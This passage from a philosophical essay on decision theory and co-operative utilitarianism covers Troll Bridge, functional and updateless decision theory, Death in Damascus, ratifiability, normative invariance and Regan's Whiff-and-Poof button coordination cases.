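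*Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows how this rule can fail. An agent gains 10 if she crosses a bridge safely and 0 if she wades through the stream. If she crosses for a stupid reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and she loses 10. She follows a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, so she crosses if her credence that she will cross is 0. Otherwise, she chooses the act with the higher expected value. The troll considers the chicken rule a stupid reason to cross.

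Suppose she can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. Crossing then looks worse than wading, so she could cross only because of the chicken rule, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and she wades. She would do so even if an explosion made her only a millionth of a unit worse off. An agent who uses logical induction and explores might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never willingly cross again.

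A commenter replied that the agent's reasoning seems sane, because she has a reason not to cross if crossing would show that her logic was inconsistent. *Troll Bridge* answers that an agent has to work out what an act would lead to before she decides that only a mad person would do it. A chess player who skipped that step might reject a good move just because she didn't expect to make it. This answer seems right, but agents who drop the chicken rule need some other protection against misleading proofs.

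*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses withholding the agent's program from the system that searches for proofs. This blocks the argument for taking the $5, because the system can no longer work out what the agent does with a proof. A commenter on the proposal complained that it separates the agent from the rest of the world again. It might also prevent the agent from proving that a copy of her will do whatever she does.

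*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) gives up the search for a single correct way to suppose that one acts differently. It compares such suppositions to credences, in that people can reasonably differ about them within some rules of coherence. An agent could then prove that crossing leads to an explosion and still expect that the bridge would hold if she crossed, so the proof would not lead her to refuse to cross. But the rules must be strong enough to rule out an agent who always takes the $5 and keeps believing that the $10 note would have been worthless.

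### Choosing the output of the procedure

Several theories try to separate useful correlations from misleading ones by changing what the agent chooses. She chooses the output of her procedure, wherever anyone uses or predicts it, rather than one physical act.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes a program that has access to its own source code, receives an input, and must choose an output. For each possible output, it considers how every program that calls it, or calls a differently written program that always gives the same result, would run. If we think of the universe as a large program that contains this one, the program can choose the output that makes the universe go best. Dai leaves the estimate of these logical consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

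Dai's proposal became known as *updateless decision theory*, because the agent follows the plan that would have seemed best before she made her observations. *Embedded Agency* uses a card game to show the advantage. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability that it is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 on each high card, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every game, so an updateless Alice hides even a low card.

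But Alice's earlier self has to foresee every situation, which isn't realistic. Garrabrant identifies a further problem for agents who learn by calculating. He wants an agent who has worked out a mathematical fact to be able to follow the plan she would have chosen before she knew it. Someone who learns about a card can return to her earlier probabilities, but a logical inductor's credences don't include a complete set of opinions about what to do after each possible calculation.

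Soares and Fallenstein discuss a version that searches for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a plan that provably leads to each, and adopts the first plan it finds. This program avoids the five-and-ten problem. If its formal system proved that the program wouldn't adopt a certain plan, the system would also prove that adopting the plan leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false supposition. The program would then adopt the plan, and the system would have proved something false.

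This version can still do badly against a person. In one game, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows that the program is a powerful predictor writes 9, and the program predicts this and writes 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* has much the same aim. On this theory, an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. When she supposes a different output, she also supposes changes in everything that depends on it, and in nothing else. Two people's acts can depend on one procedure, just as two calculators show the same sum because they compute the same function, even though neither affects the other.

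*Newcomb's problem* is a standard illustration of functional decision theory. Box A contains $1,000, and an agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would leave A, and nothing otherwise. On the evidential calculation, the expected value is $990,000 for taking B alone and $11,000 for taking both. A causal theorist takes both, because the contents are already fixed. A functional theorist takes only B, because the prediction depends on the theorist's own decision procedure.

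In the other problem, an imaginary lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so someone who follows the simple form of the evidential method doesn't smoke. Whether a person has the lesion isn't based on a prediction of their decision, so a functional theorist holds its probability fixed and smokes.

The source of the 0.8 and 0.3 therefore matters for Whiff. If Poof's act depends on the procedure they share, Whiff should compare 8 with 4.2 and push. If the numbers only reflect a gene in both their families that makes people fond of buttons, Whiff should use 0.35 for both acts and hold back. If Poof applies the procedure without mistakes, the comparison is between 10 and 6, so Whiff should push however low his output credence was. This is the result Regan wanted, but Whiff has to know who else uses the procedure,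 just as Regan's agents have to identify the other co-operators. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent is supposed to recognise her own algorithm when someone has written it in another programming language, or when an opponent copies her only 80% of the time.

### What the critics say

Schwarz, who reviewed a paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, thinks some of the theory's advice is insane. Suppose someone threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you, and you can stop him by paying $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in a similar situation again. Functional decision theory tells you not to pay, because people who wouldn't pay rarely receive such threats. Schwarz objects that you have already received one, so you can't choose not to be blackmailed.

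Yudkowsky and Soares defend a policy of refusing to pay. In their version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and can cause $1,000,000 of damage. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000. Schwarz accepts that selfish people who follow functional decision theory often do better on average, but he rejects this as the test. He would compare how well each theory does in a given decision problem, however the agent came to face it. Regan and Sobel have a similar disagreement about whether to judge a theory with everyone else's behaviour held fixed or by what happens to the people who satisfy it together.

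Comparing theories by their results also requires some limits, because someone could punish everyone who uses a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which results depend only on how the agent behaves in the problem. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, a game could punish anyone who makes the same choice as a particular functional decision theorist. Its results would depend only on behaviour, but she could never win. Schwarz doubts that any neutral definition of fairness would make their theory always do best.

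In one of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but his father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So the theory recommends that he have children, although he already exists. A reader replied that the case is inconsistent, because each ancestor must have had the same reason to have children, yet some first ancestor must have lacked it. Schwarz answered that the father's choice was only likely to match the son's, which removes the contradiction. The example is awkward for the theory because the man gains nothing by having children now.

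Schwarz thinks a better way to design agents who co-operate is to make them care about each other. If each player in a prisoner's dilemma cares as much about the other's sentence as her own, she should stay silent under causal decision theory. This is a good reply about selfish people, but Whiff and Poof already care about the same total. With an overall probability of 0.35, a perfectly benevolent Whiff who follows the causal calculation still holds back. If Poof reasons the same way, their total is 6.

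### Is there a fact about which procedure a person runs?

Functional decision theory assumes that Whiff's thinking follows some particular procedure, which Poof either shares or doesn't. A critic could deny this, because everything Whiff has done so far fits many procedures that give different outputs in this case. We could describe his thinking so narrowly that nobody else shares his procedure, or so broadly that almost every utilitarian does. Whether he should push might then depend on which description we choose.

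The comparison with calculators doesn't remove the worry, because we can say that a calculator has made a mistake only if we already know what it is supposed to compute. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a computation is.

A utilitarian has a partial answer if the procedure is written down. The text then determines what counts as a mistake, and Whiff and Poof share a procedure if both have adopted the text. This fits CU, which defines the right act by correct application of the procedure. But people interpret and misapply a text differently, and these differences affect what Poof actually does.

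Another reply is that Whiff needs only the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, which can already reflect his doubts about how similar the agents are, so the question of identity is less urgent. But if these are just conditional probabilities, Whiff has gone back to evidential decision theory and can no longer explain why a shared procedure should count and a shared gene should not.

Soares and Fallenstein's proof-searching program does not need to find its copies in advance, since a proof about the whole environment would account for them. However, it needs an exact description of the agent's algorithm, and nobody has one for Whiff.

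### Learning from the rewards one actually gets

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld and colleagues avoid impossible suppositions because their agent learns from a long series of choices and never has to know what a different act would have yielded.

In each round she chooses an act and estimates her reward. She also has *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an act and predicts the reward. Her estimates must not exceed her actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than she estimates, she must also keep testing it by doing what it recommends. She may go on rejecting it only if the total amount by which the rewards in these tests fall short of its predictions grows without limit.

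In one example, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 if her program chooses the certain reward and 0 otherwise. An agent who knew her choice in advance would always prefer the other option, so no agent can both know everything about this problem and choose the best option.

The learner has no such difficulty. One hypothesis recommends the certain reward and promises 1/2. Following it always yields the promised reward, so she must eventually stop rejecting it and estimate at least 1/2 in every later round. In the long run, her average reward must be at least as high as her average estimate, and the gamble yields nothing whenever she takes it. The proportion of rounds in which she takes the certain reward therefore approaches 1. A similar argument shows that she learns to take only box B in Newcomb's problem.

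Suppose Whiff faces many button cases, and in the rounds when he pushes, Poof pushes 80% of the time, in no pattern that Whiff could work out beforehand. If Whiff meets the criterion, his average result will eventually be at least 8. Here the learning approach agrees with the evidential calculation, as Oesterheld and colleagues say it generally does in problems with predictors. The guarantee holds only in the long run, so if Whiff has just one pair of buttons, he has to estimate the 80% from other cases that he considers similar.

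If Poof is learning too, the frequencies depend on both of them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such learners can settle arbitrarily close to any mixture of outcomes that gives each more than he could guarantee by always doing one act. With Regan's buttons, neither act guarantees more than 0. So Whiff and Poof could both meet the criterion if they both push almost every time, if they both hold back almost every time and average about 6, or if they choose different acts in nine rounds out of ten and average about 1.

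## Judging whether a recommendation is settled

Two learners can stop changing their behaviour while they still get only about 6 a round from Regan's buttons instead of 10. So it matters what someone has checked when she concludes that a recommendation is settled. She could use any of four tests:

- *Ending*: the evaluation has stopped and produced an output.
- *Agreement*: there is at least one fixed point, and every fixed point gives the agent the same act.
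- *Survival*: if the agent learns the recommendation and evaluates again, she gets the same recommendation.
- *Convergence*: as the agent goes on evaluating, her credences approach fixed values.

A procedure can pass one of these tests and fail another. The rule for the three people in a ring passes the agreement test, because its only fixed point is for nobody to push, but from some initial guesses, repeated revision never ends. The procedure "push if and only if your credence today that this procedure outputs 'push' is below 0.8" fails the agreement test because it has no fixed point, and an agent who became certain that the output was "push" would change it. Yet the procedure outputs a definite act every day, and a logical inductor's credence in "push" approaches 0.8.

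Convergence is also hard to detect, because there is no general way to calculate how long a logical inductor's credences will take to get close to their limits. Whiff might be unable to tell that his credence has already reached its final value, but he may not need to. If he thinks Poof is 60% likely to push, he only has to know that further calculation won't lower this credence below 3/8, the threshold for pushing. But a credence that approached exactly 3/8, falling above it one day and below it the next, would converge while the recommended act kept changing.

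### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him they have an appointment the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because the appointment was always in Aleppo.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned this story into a decision problem in 1978. Death writes his appointments in advance, based on very accurate predictions of where people will go, and the man knows this. Suppose the predictions are perfect and the man cares only about surviving. If his credence that he will go to Aleppo is *q*, his credence that Death will be there is also *q*. The causal calculation then gives him a 1 − *q* chance of surviving in Aleppo and a *q* chance in Damascus.

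If *q* is 0.7, the calculation recommends staying in Damascus, and the evaluation has ended in the ordinary sense. But once he decides to stay, *q* falls to 0, and the same calculation recommends Aleppo. If he then decides on Aleppo, it recommends Damascus again.

Both decisions lack what Richard Jeffrey called *ratifiability*. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act looks at least as good as every alternative under the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. This is the survival test applied to a decision. The test requires a gap between deciding and acting, because the agent has to suppose that she has decided on one act and then ask what would happen if she did another.

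Jeffrey hoped that ratifiability would bring evidential decision theory into line with causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent has decided to take only box B. She is confident that it contains the million, and taking both boxes would get her another $1,000, so her decision isn't ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, she expects box B to be empty, and taking both still gets her $1,000 more than taking B alone, so that decision is ratifiable.

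A functional decision theorist would reject this result. When she supposes that she takes both boxes, she also supposes that the predictor foresaw it, so her decision to take only box B looks just as good after she has made it. Whether a recommendation survives therefore depends on what the agent holds fixed when she considers the alternatives. Anyone who uses the survival test to judge between decision theories must first defend a view about what to hold fixed.

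### Deliberation as a change in credence

The man in Damascus can move gradually from 0.7 instead of jumping to 0. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Brian Skyrms treated each calculation as new information about what the agent is likely to do. The agent shifts her credences towards the acts that currently look better than average, then recalculates, and repeats this until her credences stop changing.

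One such rule raises the credence in each act by the amount that act's expected value exceeds the current average, then rescales the credences so that they sum to 1. If survival is worth 1 and *q* is 0.7, Aleppo is worth 0.3 and Damascus 0.7. The average, weighted by the man's credences, is 0.42. Damascus exceeds this by 0.28, so its credence rises from 0.3 to 0.58 before rescaling, and *q* falls to 0.7/1.28, or about 0.55. The next two rounds reduce *q* to 0.52 and 0.51, and it converges to 1/2, where the two cities look equally good. It converges because the adjustments are gradual; a man who became certain of his choice after every calculation would keep switching between the cities forever.

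The agent's credences have now converged, but he still has to go somewhere. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) defends "Piaf's maxim", that a rational person can't foresee regretting her own decisions. Arntzenius argues that standard evidential decision theory violates a version of this maxim and that standard causal decision theory doesn't. For cases like this one, he and David Wallace proposed that deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, which leaves the agent with a credence in each act instead of a commitment to one.

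The proposal responds to a button case by Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he thinks that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button. Suppose that pressing is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, that not pressing is worth 0, and that he is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 5% likely if he doesn't. If he is almost sure he won't press, he thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, so the causal calculation recommends pressing. If he then decides to press, the expected value of pressing falls to −80. Egan thought it obvious that Paul shouldn't press and concluded that such cases refute causal decision theory.

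Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, replies that Egan misapplied the theory by making agents commit before they had processed all their information about what their acts would cause. Paul's inclination to press is part of that information. With these numbers, his deliberation stops when his credence that he will press is 1/17, or about 6%. At that point he thinks he is 10% likely to be a psychopath, so pressing and not pressing are both worth 0. Unlike Arntzenius, Joyce thinks an agent may rationally do something she knows she will regret, provided she chose it in the light of everything she knew beforehand.

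Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases the proposal by Arntzenius and Wallace depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. He tentatively prefers Joyce's version, in which deliberation proceeds in much the same way. This version has the advantage of describing what people do, since the man ends up in one city, not a mixture of two. But when deliberation stops, it permits Paul to press the button, which many people find as hard to accept as the original recommendation.

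Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) raises a more serious difficulty for anyone who relies on convergence. Suppose the man can pay a small fee to let a coin decide where he goes, and Death can't predict coins. Paying gives him a 50% chance of survival, whereas Death will certainly find him if he chooses for himself. But when *q* is 1/2, the causal calculation also gives him a 50% chance in each city, so paying for the coin seems like a waste of money. His credences have stopped changing, yet he is about to refuse the only option that could save him. Someone who faced this choice many times, and had to keep her estimates consistent with her rewards, would soon stop expecting to survive half the time without the coin.

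Fusco (2023) defends causal decision theory against a formal argument by Adam Elga, partly by working out what follows from the theory's advice depending on what an agent expects to do. This reasonably explains why the advice changes, but it doesn't by itself show which advice to follow.

### Two acts that confirm themselves

Hare and Hedden call this feature Decision Dependence in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*. A theory has it if what you ought to do, given your beliefs, sometimes depends on what you believe you will do. Each decision frustrates itself in Damascus, while each reinforces itself in Whiff's correlated case.

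Poof's chance of pushing there was 0.8 if the shared procedure outputs "push" for Whiff and 0.3 otherwise, so if Whiff's output credence in "push" is *c*, the overall probability that Poof pushes is

0.8*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*) = 0.3 + 0.5*c*.

The causal calculation recommends pushing if this is above 3/8, which means that *c* must be above 0.15.

| Output credence in "push" | Probability that Poof pushes | Value of pushing | Value of holding back |
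|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.375 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 1.2 |

Suppose Whiff starts with a credence of 0.1 that he will push, and does whatever the procedure outputs. The calculation recommends holding back. As he comes to expect this, his credence in "push" approaches 0, and the advantage of holding back grows from 0.4 towards 1.2. If he starts at 0.2 and follows the adjustment rule from Damascus, his credence rises to 0.39, 0.72 and 0.88, and approaches 1. Pushing and holding back are both ratifiable, and deliberation converges on one or the other. If he may randomise, the threshold of 0.15 is also a fixed point, but after even a slight change in either direction, deliberation moves him further from it.

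So Whiff's recommendation can pass the tests of ending, survival and convergence because of a number he started with. If the 0.1 was only a hunch, further deliberation makes him more confident in the act it favoured instead of correcting the hunch. That act has an expected result of 4.2, while the other self-confirming act has an expected result of 8.

Whiff could compare those two figures and choose the better self-confirming act. A causal theorist will object that this reintroduces the evidential method. That objection is good if the correlation comes from a shared gene, but not if it comes from the shared procedure. On the evidential and functional calculations, pushing is better at every credence strictly between 0 and 1, so only one of the two self-confirming answers remains. Whether the case passes the agreement test therefore depends on the earlier dispute about what an agent should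 hold fixed.

### Can doing an act make it right?

The questions so far have been about what an agent should do given her beliefs. Theories like Regan's define rightness without reference to what anyone believes they will do, but they raise a similar question about whether an act can be right if the agent does it and wrong if she doesn't.

Erik Carlson proposed in 1995 that an act's moral status doesn't depend on which of the available acts the agent performs. He calls this principle *normative invariance*, a name he credits to Wlodek Rabinowicz. Act utilitarianism respects the principle in Regan's original case. Because Poof's act is fixed independently of Whiff's, act utilitarianism requires the same act of Whiff whether or not he does it.

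Other theories violate the principle. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, discusses strong actualism, on which an act is permissible if no alternative would be better for the people who actually exist. Suppose we can create Joy, who would certainly be happy, and nobody else is affected. If we don't create her, that is worse for nobody who actually exists, so we have done nothing wrong. If we do create her, not creating her would have been worse for her, and therefore wrong. Spencer calls not creating Joy *attractively permissible*, because it is permissible if and only if we choose it.

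Suppose we can create Misery, whose life would be miserable. If we create her, doing so is wrong because it is worse for her. If we don't, there is nobody for whom creating her would have been worse, so strong actualism implies that creating her was permissible. Creating Misery is *elusively permissible*, which means that it is permissible only as long as we don't do it.

Philosophers call violations of the principle "normative variance", and critics have three main arguments against it. John Broome simply finds it implausible that what someone ought to do depends on what she does. The second argument, from Krister Bykvist and Caspar Hare, concerns cases in which whichever act the agent did would be wrong and some other act would be right. Strong actualism produces such a case if we must create either Misery or someone equally miserable, because it implies that we ought to have created whichever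 of them we didn't. Like the man in Damascus, we then know before choosing that we will do the wrong thing, and it hardly helps that a right act is available.

The third argument concerns deliberation. If an act's status depends on whether I do it, I have to know whether I will do it before I can work out whether it is right. But if I already know what I will do, I have nothing left to deliberate about.

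In *Violations of Normative Invariance*, Bykvist (2007) nevertheless denies that the dependence itself is paradoxical. He thinks a theory should be judged by whether the agent can comply with it. Frances Howard-Snyder goes further in *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!* (2008). She gives five counterexamples to normative invariance and concludes that any version modified to avoid them would be uninteresting.

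Spencer takes a middle position, accepting attractive permissions and rejecting elusive ones. His reason is a principle he calls Stability, which says that if some fact makes it permissible to choose an act, that fact would still have held if the agent had chosen it. Otherwise, she could never use the permission. Stability rules out elusive permissions, assuming that the facts that make an act permissible guarantee its permissibility and that elusive permissions always depend on such facts. The argument doesn't require these facts to hold when the agent chooses something else, so attractive permissions remain possible.

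He finds the same asymmetry in belief. An honest person may have good evidence that she would make a good politician. But if her believing this is strong evidence against it, she isn't permitted to believe it, no matter how probable it is when she doesn't believe it. He also points out that his moral principle is similar to ratifiability, a condition on rational choice that Egan, Harper and others defend. Ratifiability requires that an act still maximize expected value on the supposition that the agent chooses it.

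Adoption gives a more familiar example of an attractive permission. Suppose you could adopt either of two children and would benefit the second slightly more. If you adopt the first, he becomes your own child, and you may be permitted to benefit your own child even though you could have benefited a stranger slightly more. On this view, adopting the first child is permissible if and only if you do adopt him.

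Spencer answers the argument about deliberation by expecting less of deliberation. It can't always identify the permissible acts, but it can identify those that would be permissible if chosen. An agent who picks one of these won't have acted wrongly. He compares her to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equal bales of hay and needs an act of will to choose one. Cohen (2020), in *An actualist explanation of the procreation asymmetry*, considers what to do if you don't know which world is actual. Someone who doesn't create a happy child should expect that actual people will be at least as well off as they could have been, so her choice is permissible given what she knows.

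This defence is reasonable where the self-confirming acts are equally acceptable. It's less satisfactory for Whiff. Pushing and holding back would each pass Spencer's test on the causal calculation, but their expected results are 8 and 4.2, measured by the only value either agent cares about. A utilitarian who accepts attractive permissions therefore accepts much of what Regan complained about in AU.

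She also can't assume that AU always gives her something right to do. In *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, Gustafsson (2019) describes someone choosing between investment banking and voluntary work. He is selfish, so he will become a banker and won't do much good with his money, an outcome worth 1. In the nearest possible world where he volunteers, he is more altruistic, and the outcome is worth 2. But if he were in that world and became a banker, he would still be altruistic and would give a lot of money away, which is worth 3. So banking is wrong because volunteering would be better, but if he volunteered, that would also be wrong, because banking would then be better.

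The earlier result that AU always has a fixed point in finite cases assumed a fixed table of outcomes. Gustafsson's example has no such table, because the value of becoming a banker depends on what kind of person makes the choice. One could object that when we imagine the man choosing differently, we should change only his choice and not his character. Gustafsson replies that we would then evaluate volunteering by imagining someone who volunteers against his own judgement and desires. He doesn't think normative variance is very worrying in itself, provided that an agent can always comply with morality, but his example shows that objective act consequentialism doesn't guarantee this.

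### A partner who makes every belief false

Regan found a case of the same kind for CU. Whiff acts before Poof. If Whiff believes that Poof is willing to co-operate, this belief makes Poof unwilling, and if Whiff believes that Poof is unwilling, it makes Poof willing. CU requires Whiff to have a correct belief about Poof's willingness, which is impossible here, so CU conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

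This differs from ordinary ignorance, which someone could cure by telling the agent the truth. Here, telling Whiff the truth would make it false.

Regan offers two remedies. The first is to rewrite CU so that nobody disposed to respond in this perverse way counts as a co-operator. Whiff could then correctly treat Poof as a non-co-operator, and CU would remain adaptable. But Regan thinks this is hard on Poof, who may in fact be as co-operative as anyone could wish and would be excluded only because of how he would have responded to a different belief. The second is the weaker "satisfy CU if possible", which would excuse Whiff but would not be adaptable in such cases.

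Excluding Poof also seems to be an incomplete remedy. CU requires Whiff to know how non-co-operators behave, so the problem returns if Poof's behaviour is perverse as well as his willingness to co-operate. If he pushes exactly when Whiff expects him not to, Whiff still cannot form a correct belief about what he will do.

Regan argues that such cases are rare and pathological, and that any plausible adaptable theory will share the difficulty because it will have to require beliefs about other agents. He also notes that a theory that requires only acts avoids the formal objection but leaves its followers with the same practical problem. He concludes that the difficulty is troublesome but not devastating, and that it needs more thought.

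Credences help with the practical problem. Suppose Poof is willing, and will push, exactly when Whiff's credence that Poof is willing is below 1/2. A credence very close to 1/2 could then be well calibrated over many such cases, and since 1/2 is above the threshold of 3/8, Whiff would have reason to push. He still wouldn't satisfy CU, which requires him to be right about Poof in this particular case.

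A partner who responded in the opposite way would create a problem that Regan doesn't discuss. If Poof is willing exactly when Whiff believes he is, either belief Whiff holds will be correct. If Whiff believes Poof is willing, they both push and get 10. If Whiff believes Poof is unwilling, Poof holds back, Whiff correctly does the same, and they get 6. Whiff seems to satisfy CU in both cases, because Regan's definition of adaptability ignores the direct effects of using the procedure. The guarantee against the worse outcome therefore depends on beliefs not bringing about the facts they are about.

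### When a group stops

Even without perverse partners, P doesn't always determine whether agents should act or repeat earlier steps. Suppose Whiff and Poof have made no mistakes, have removed everyone who has, and reach step 6 together. Each must return to step 2 if the other does, and must otherwise go on to act. They therefore follow P if both act or if both return to step 2, but if only one returns, both violate it.

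Regan recognises that this has the same structure as his complaint about AU. P specifies definite directions for each agent, given what the other does, but not when the pair should stop. He denies that P is circular, because what Whiff ought to do depends on what Poof *does*, not on what Poof ought to do. He also expects any plausible consequentialist theory to have a similar feature.

It matters less here than it does for AU. The two ways of satisfying AU are worth 10 and 6, but the followers of P carry out the same plan whenever they stop, so an extra round only takes more time. In practice, Regan suggests, each co-operator can assume that the others will stop at the first opportunity, which is true if they all assume it.

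### Several equally good plans

A tie between plans is more serious, because the agents have to choose the same one. Regan changes his table so that the outcome is worth 10 if both push, 10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. AU does no worse than CU here, since the outcome is worth 10 whenever both agents satisfy AU. But neither theory determines which of the two plans Whiff should follow.

Regan's revised version of P lets each agent pick a tentative plan and check whether everyone has picked the same one. If not, they all try again without removing anyone. He says they will eventually succeed. If two agents pick at random between two plans, they will fail ten times in a row once in 1,024 cases. But if each responds to a mismatch by switching to the plan the other just picked, they will swap plans forever, as in the cycles produced by revising two outputs at once.

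Without repeated attempts, people need another way to match. Regan recommends three techniques but makes clear that they are practical aids and won't always lead someone to satisfy CU.

Regan takes the use of cues from Thomas Schelling. Suppose Whiff and Poof must each write "heads" or "tails", and succeed if they write the same word. The table of values is the same as before, but most people would write "heads". Of the 42 people Schelling asked, 36 did so, which gives two of them chosen at random roughly a three-in-four chance of matching. A cue can work even if people wouldn't otherwise favour it. Regan's example is a choice among the baseball players Ted Williams, Joe DiMaggio and Sandy Koufax. There is no reason to expect Koufax to be the most popular, but people who are trying to match will notice that he is the only pitcher.

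David Lewis used this kind of *salience* to help explain how conventions arise. People tend to choose the option that stands out when they have no stronger reason for choosing, and they expect one another to do so. Past success can make an option stand out, so a lucky match can become a custom. A precedent can also help two agents act differently from each other, since each can repeat what it did when they last succeeded.

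Salience helps Whiff only if he expects Poof to notice the same feature and to expect the same of him. Regan admits that there is no strict logical argument for writing "heads". So a salient plan still stands once the agents learn that they both expect it, but other plans may too. Regan's reliance on what seems obvious is also awkward, because he rejects Mackie's claim that two act-utilitarians would obviously both push. His defence is that he uses cues to choose among plans that CU already ranks as best, not to rule out a worse result that the theory permits.

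That defence doesn't cover his next technique, which is to aim for an inferior plan because it stands out. Suppose two agents have three ways to match, worth 2, 3 and 3, and any mismatch is worth 0. With no cue to distinguish the two best plans, agents who pick between them at random will match half the time and average 1.5. They can do better by both choosing the plan worth 2, which stands out because no other plan has that value.

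The remaining technique is to randomise. Suppose the result is worth 3 if both agents hold back, 4 if exactly one pushes, and 0 if both push. If each agent tosses a fair coin, they will average 2.75, which is worse than the 3 they can get by both holding back. But if each pushes with probability 1/5, they will average 3.2, the best they can do while following the same instructions.

J. J. C. Smart had recommended this policy to act-utilitarians, but Regan objects that AU doesn't require it. If Poof pushes with probability 1/5, both of Whiff's possible acts have an expected value of 3.2, so either satisfies AU. Once Whiff learns the policy, he has no reason to depart from it, but his only reason to follow it is the plan itself. The policy is therefore stable only in the weak sense that a credence of 1/2 is stable in Damascus.

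Regan combines these techniques in a larger case. On 1,000 occasions a year, someone would benefit from crossing a lawn, and the best number of crossings is 100. If everyone crosses with probability 1/10 on each occasion, the total will be between about 80 and 120 in most years. If the same 100 people each have ten of these occasions, they can get exactly 100 crossings by each crossing once. Real walkers can also consider how much of a hurry they are in and whether they are wearing cleated shoes. Nobody can calculate which of the enormous number of best patterns to join, but with these aids people could probably do better than if everyone kept off the grass.

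### The tests compared

The table applies the four tests to examples from this section and earlier ones. "Fixed points" here are definite acts or beliefs, not randomised ones. The program that takes $5 instead of $10 because of a misleading proof passes every test, so a recommendation can be completely settled and still be bad.

| Example | Does the evaluation end? | Do all fixed points agree? | Does the recommendation survive? | Do credences converge? |
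|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent does whatever the other does, and both revise at once | Only if they start by matching | No, there are two | Yes, at either fixed point | Only if they start equal |
| Whiff matches Poof and Poof opposes Whiff | No | There are none | No | Only if both start at 1/2 |
| Three people in a ring | Not from every starting point | Yes, nobody pushes | Yes | Not from every starting point |
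| Two FairBots with large enough limits on proof length | Yes | Yes, both co-operate | Yes | Yes |
| The program that takes the $5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Push if your credence in 'push' is below 0.8" | Yes, each day | There are none | No | Yes, to 0.8 |
| Death in Damascus | Yes, for a single calculation | There are none | No | Yes, to 1/2, if adjustments are gradual |
| Whiff's correlated case, on the causal calculation | Yes, for a single calculation | No, there are two | Yes, for either act | Yes, to 0 or 1, unless he starts at 0.15 |
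| Followers of P with one best plan | Yes, but P doesn't fix when | Yes about the plan, no about when to stop | Yes | P uses beliefs, not credences |
| Followers of the revised P with tied plans | Once they pick the same plan | No | Yes, once they match | P uses beliefs, not credences |
| The perverse partner | Not with a correct belief | There are none | No | They can, to 1/2, if that is Poof's threshold |

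## Using a procedure to decide which procedure to use

Even if a procedure gives a settled recommendation, running it may do more harm than following the recommendation does good. CU is vulnerable to this problem because it requires agents to run a procedure, and Regan's definition of adaptability ignores the direct effects of running it.

In *The Theory of Co-operative Utilitarianism*, the chapter of his book that answers objections, Regan describes two ways this can matter. Deliberating takes time and effort, which may be worth more than anything the agents could gain from the buttons. A mad telepath might also be monitoring Whiff's thinking, intending to blow up Macy's department store if Whiff applies CU.

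### The telepath and the levels of decision

Whiff could respond by first deciding how to decide. Regan calls the choice between pushing and not pushing the first-level decision. At the second level, Whiff chooses a method for making that decision, such as applying CU, applying AU or tossing a coin. He can apply CU at this level too, by treating the methods as his possible acts and counting the explosion among their results. Suppose Poof is selfish and won't push, and the explosion would reduce the outcome's value by 100.

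| Whiff's first-level method | Value from the buttons | Loss from the explosion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply CU | 6 | 100 | −94 |
| Apply AU | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Toss a coin | 3 on average | 0 | 3 on average |

CU, applied at the second level, directs Whiff not to apply CU at the first. He uses AU instead, holds back, and Macy's survives.

This works only if the telepath doesn't mind Whiff applying CU at the second level. If the telepath does mind, Whiff has to choose his second-level method at a third level, and the telepath may object to that as well. Deciding also takes time and effort at each level, so adding levels doesn't solve the problem.

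Applying CU at a higher level can still be useful. If the telepath is angry only when Whiff and Poof use different methods, they have a new co-ordination problem about which method to use. CU solves that problem as well as it solves the original one.

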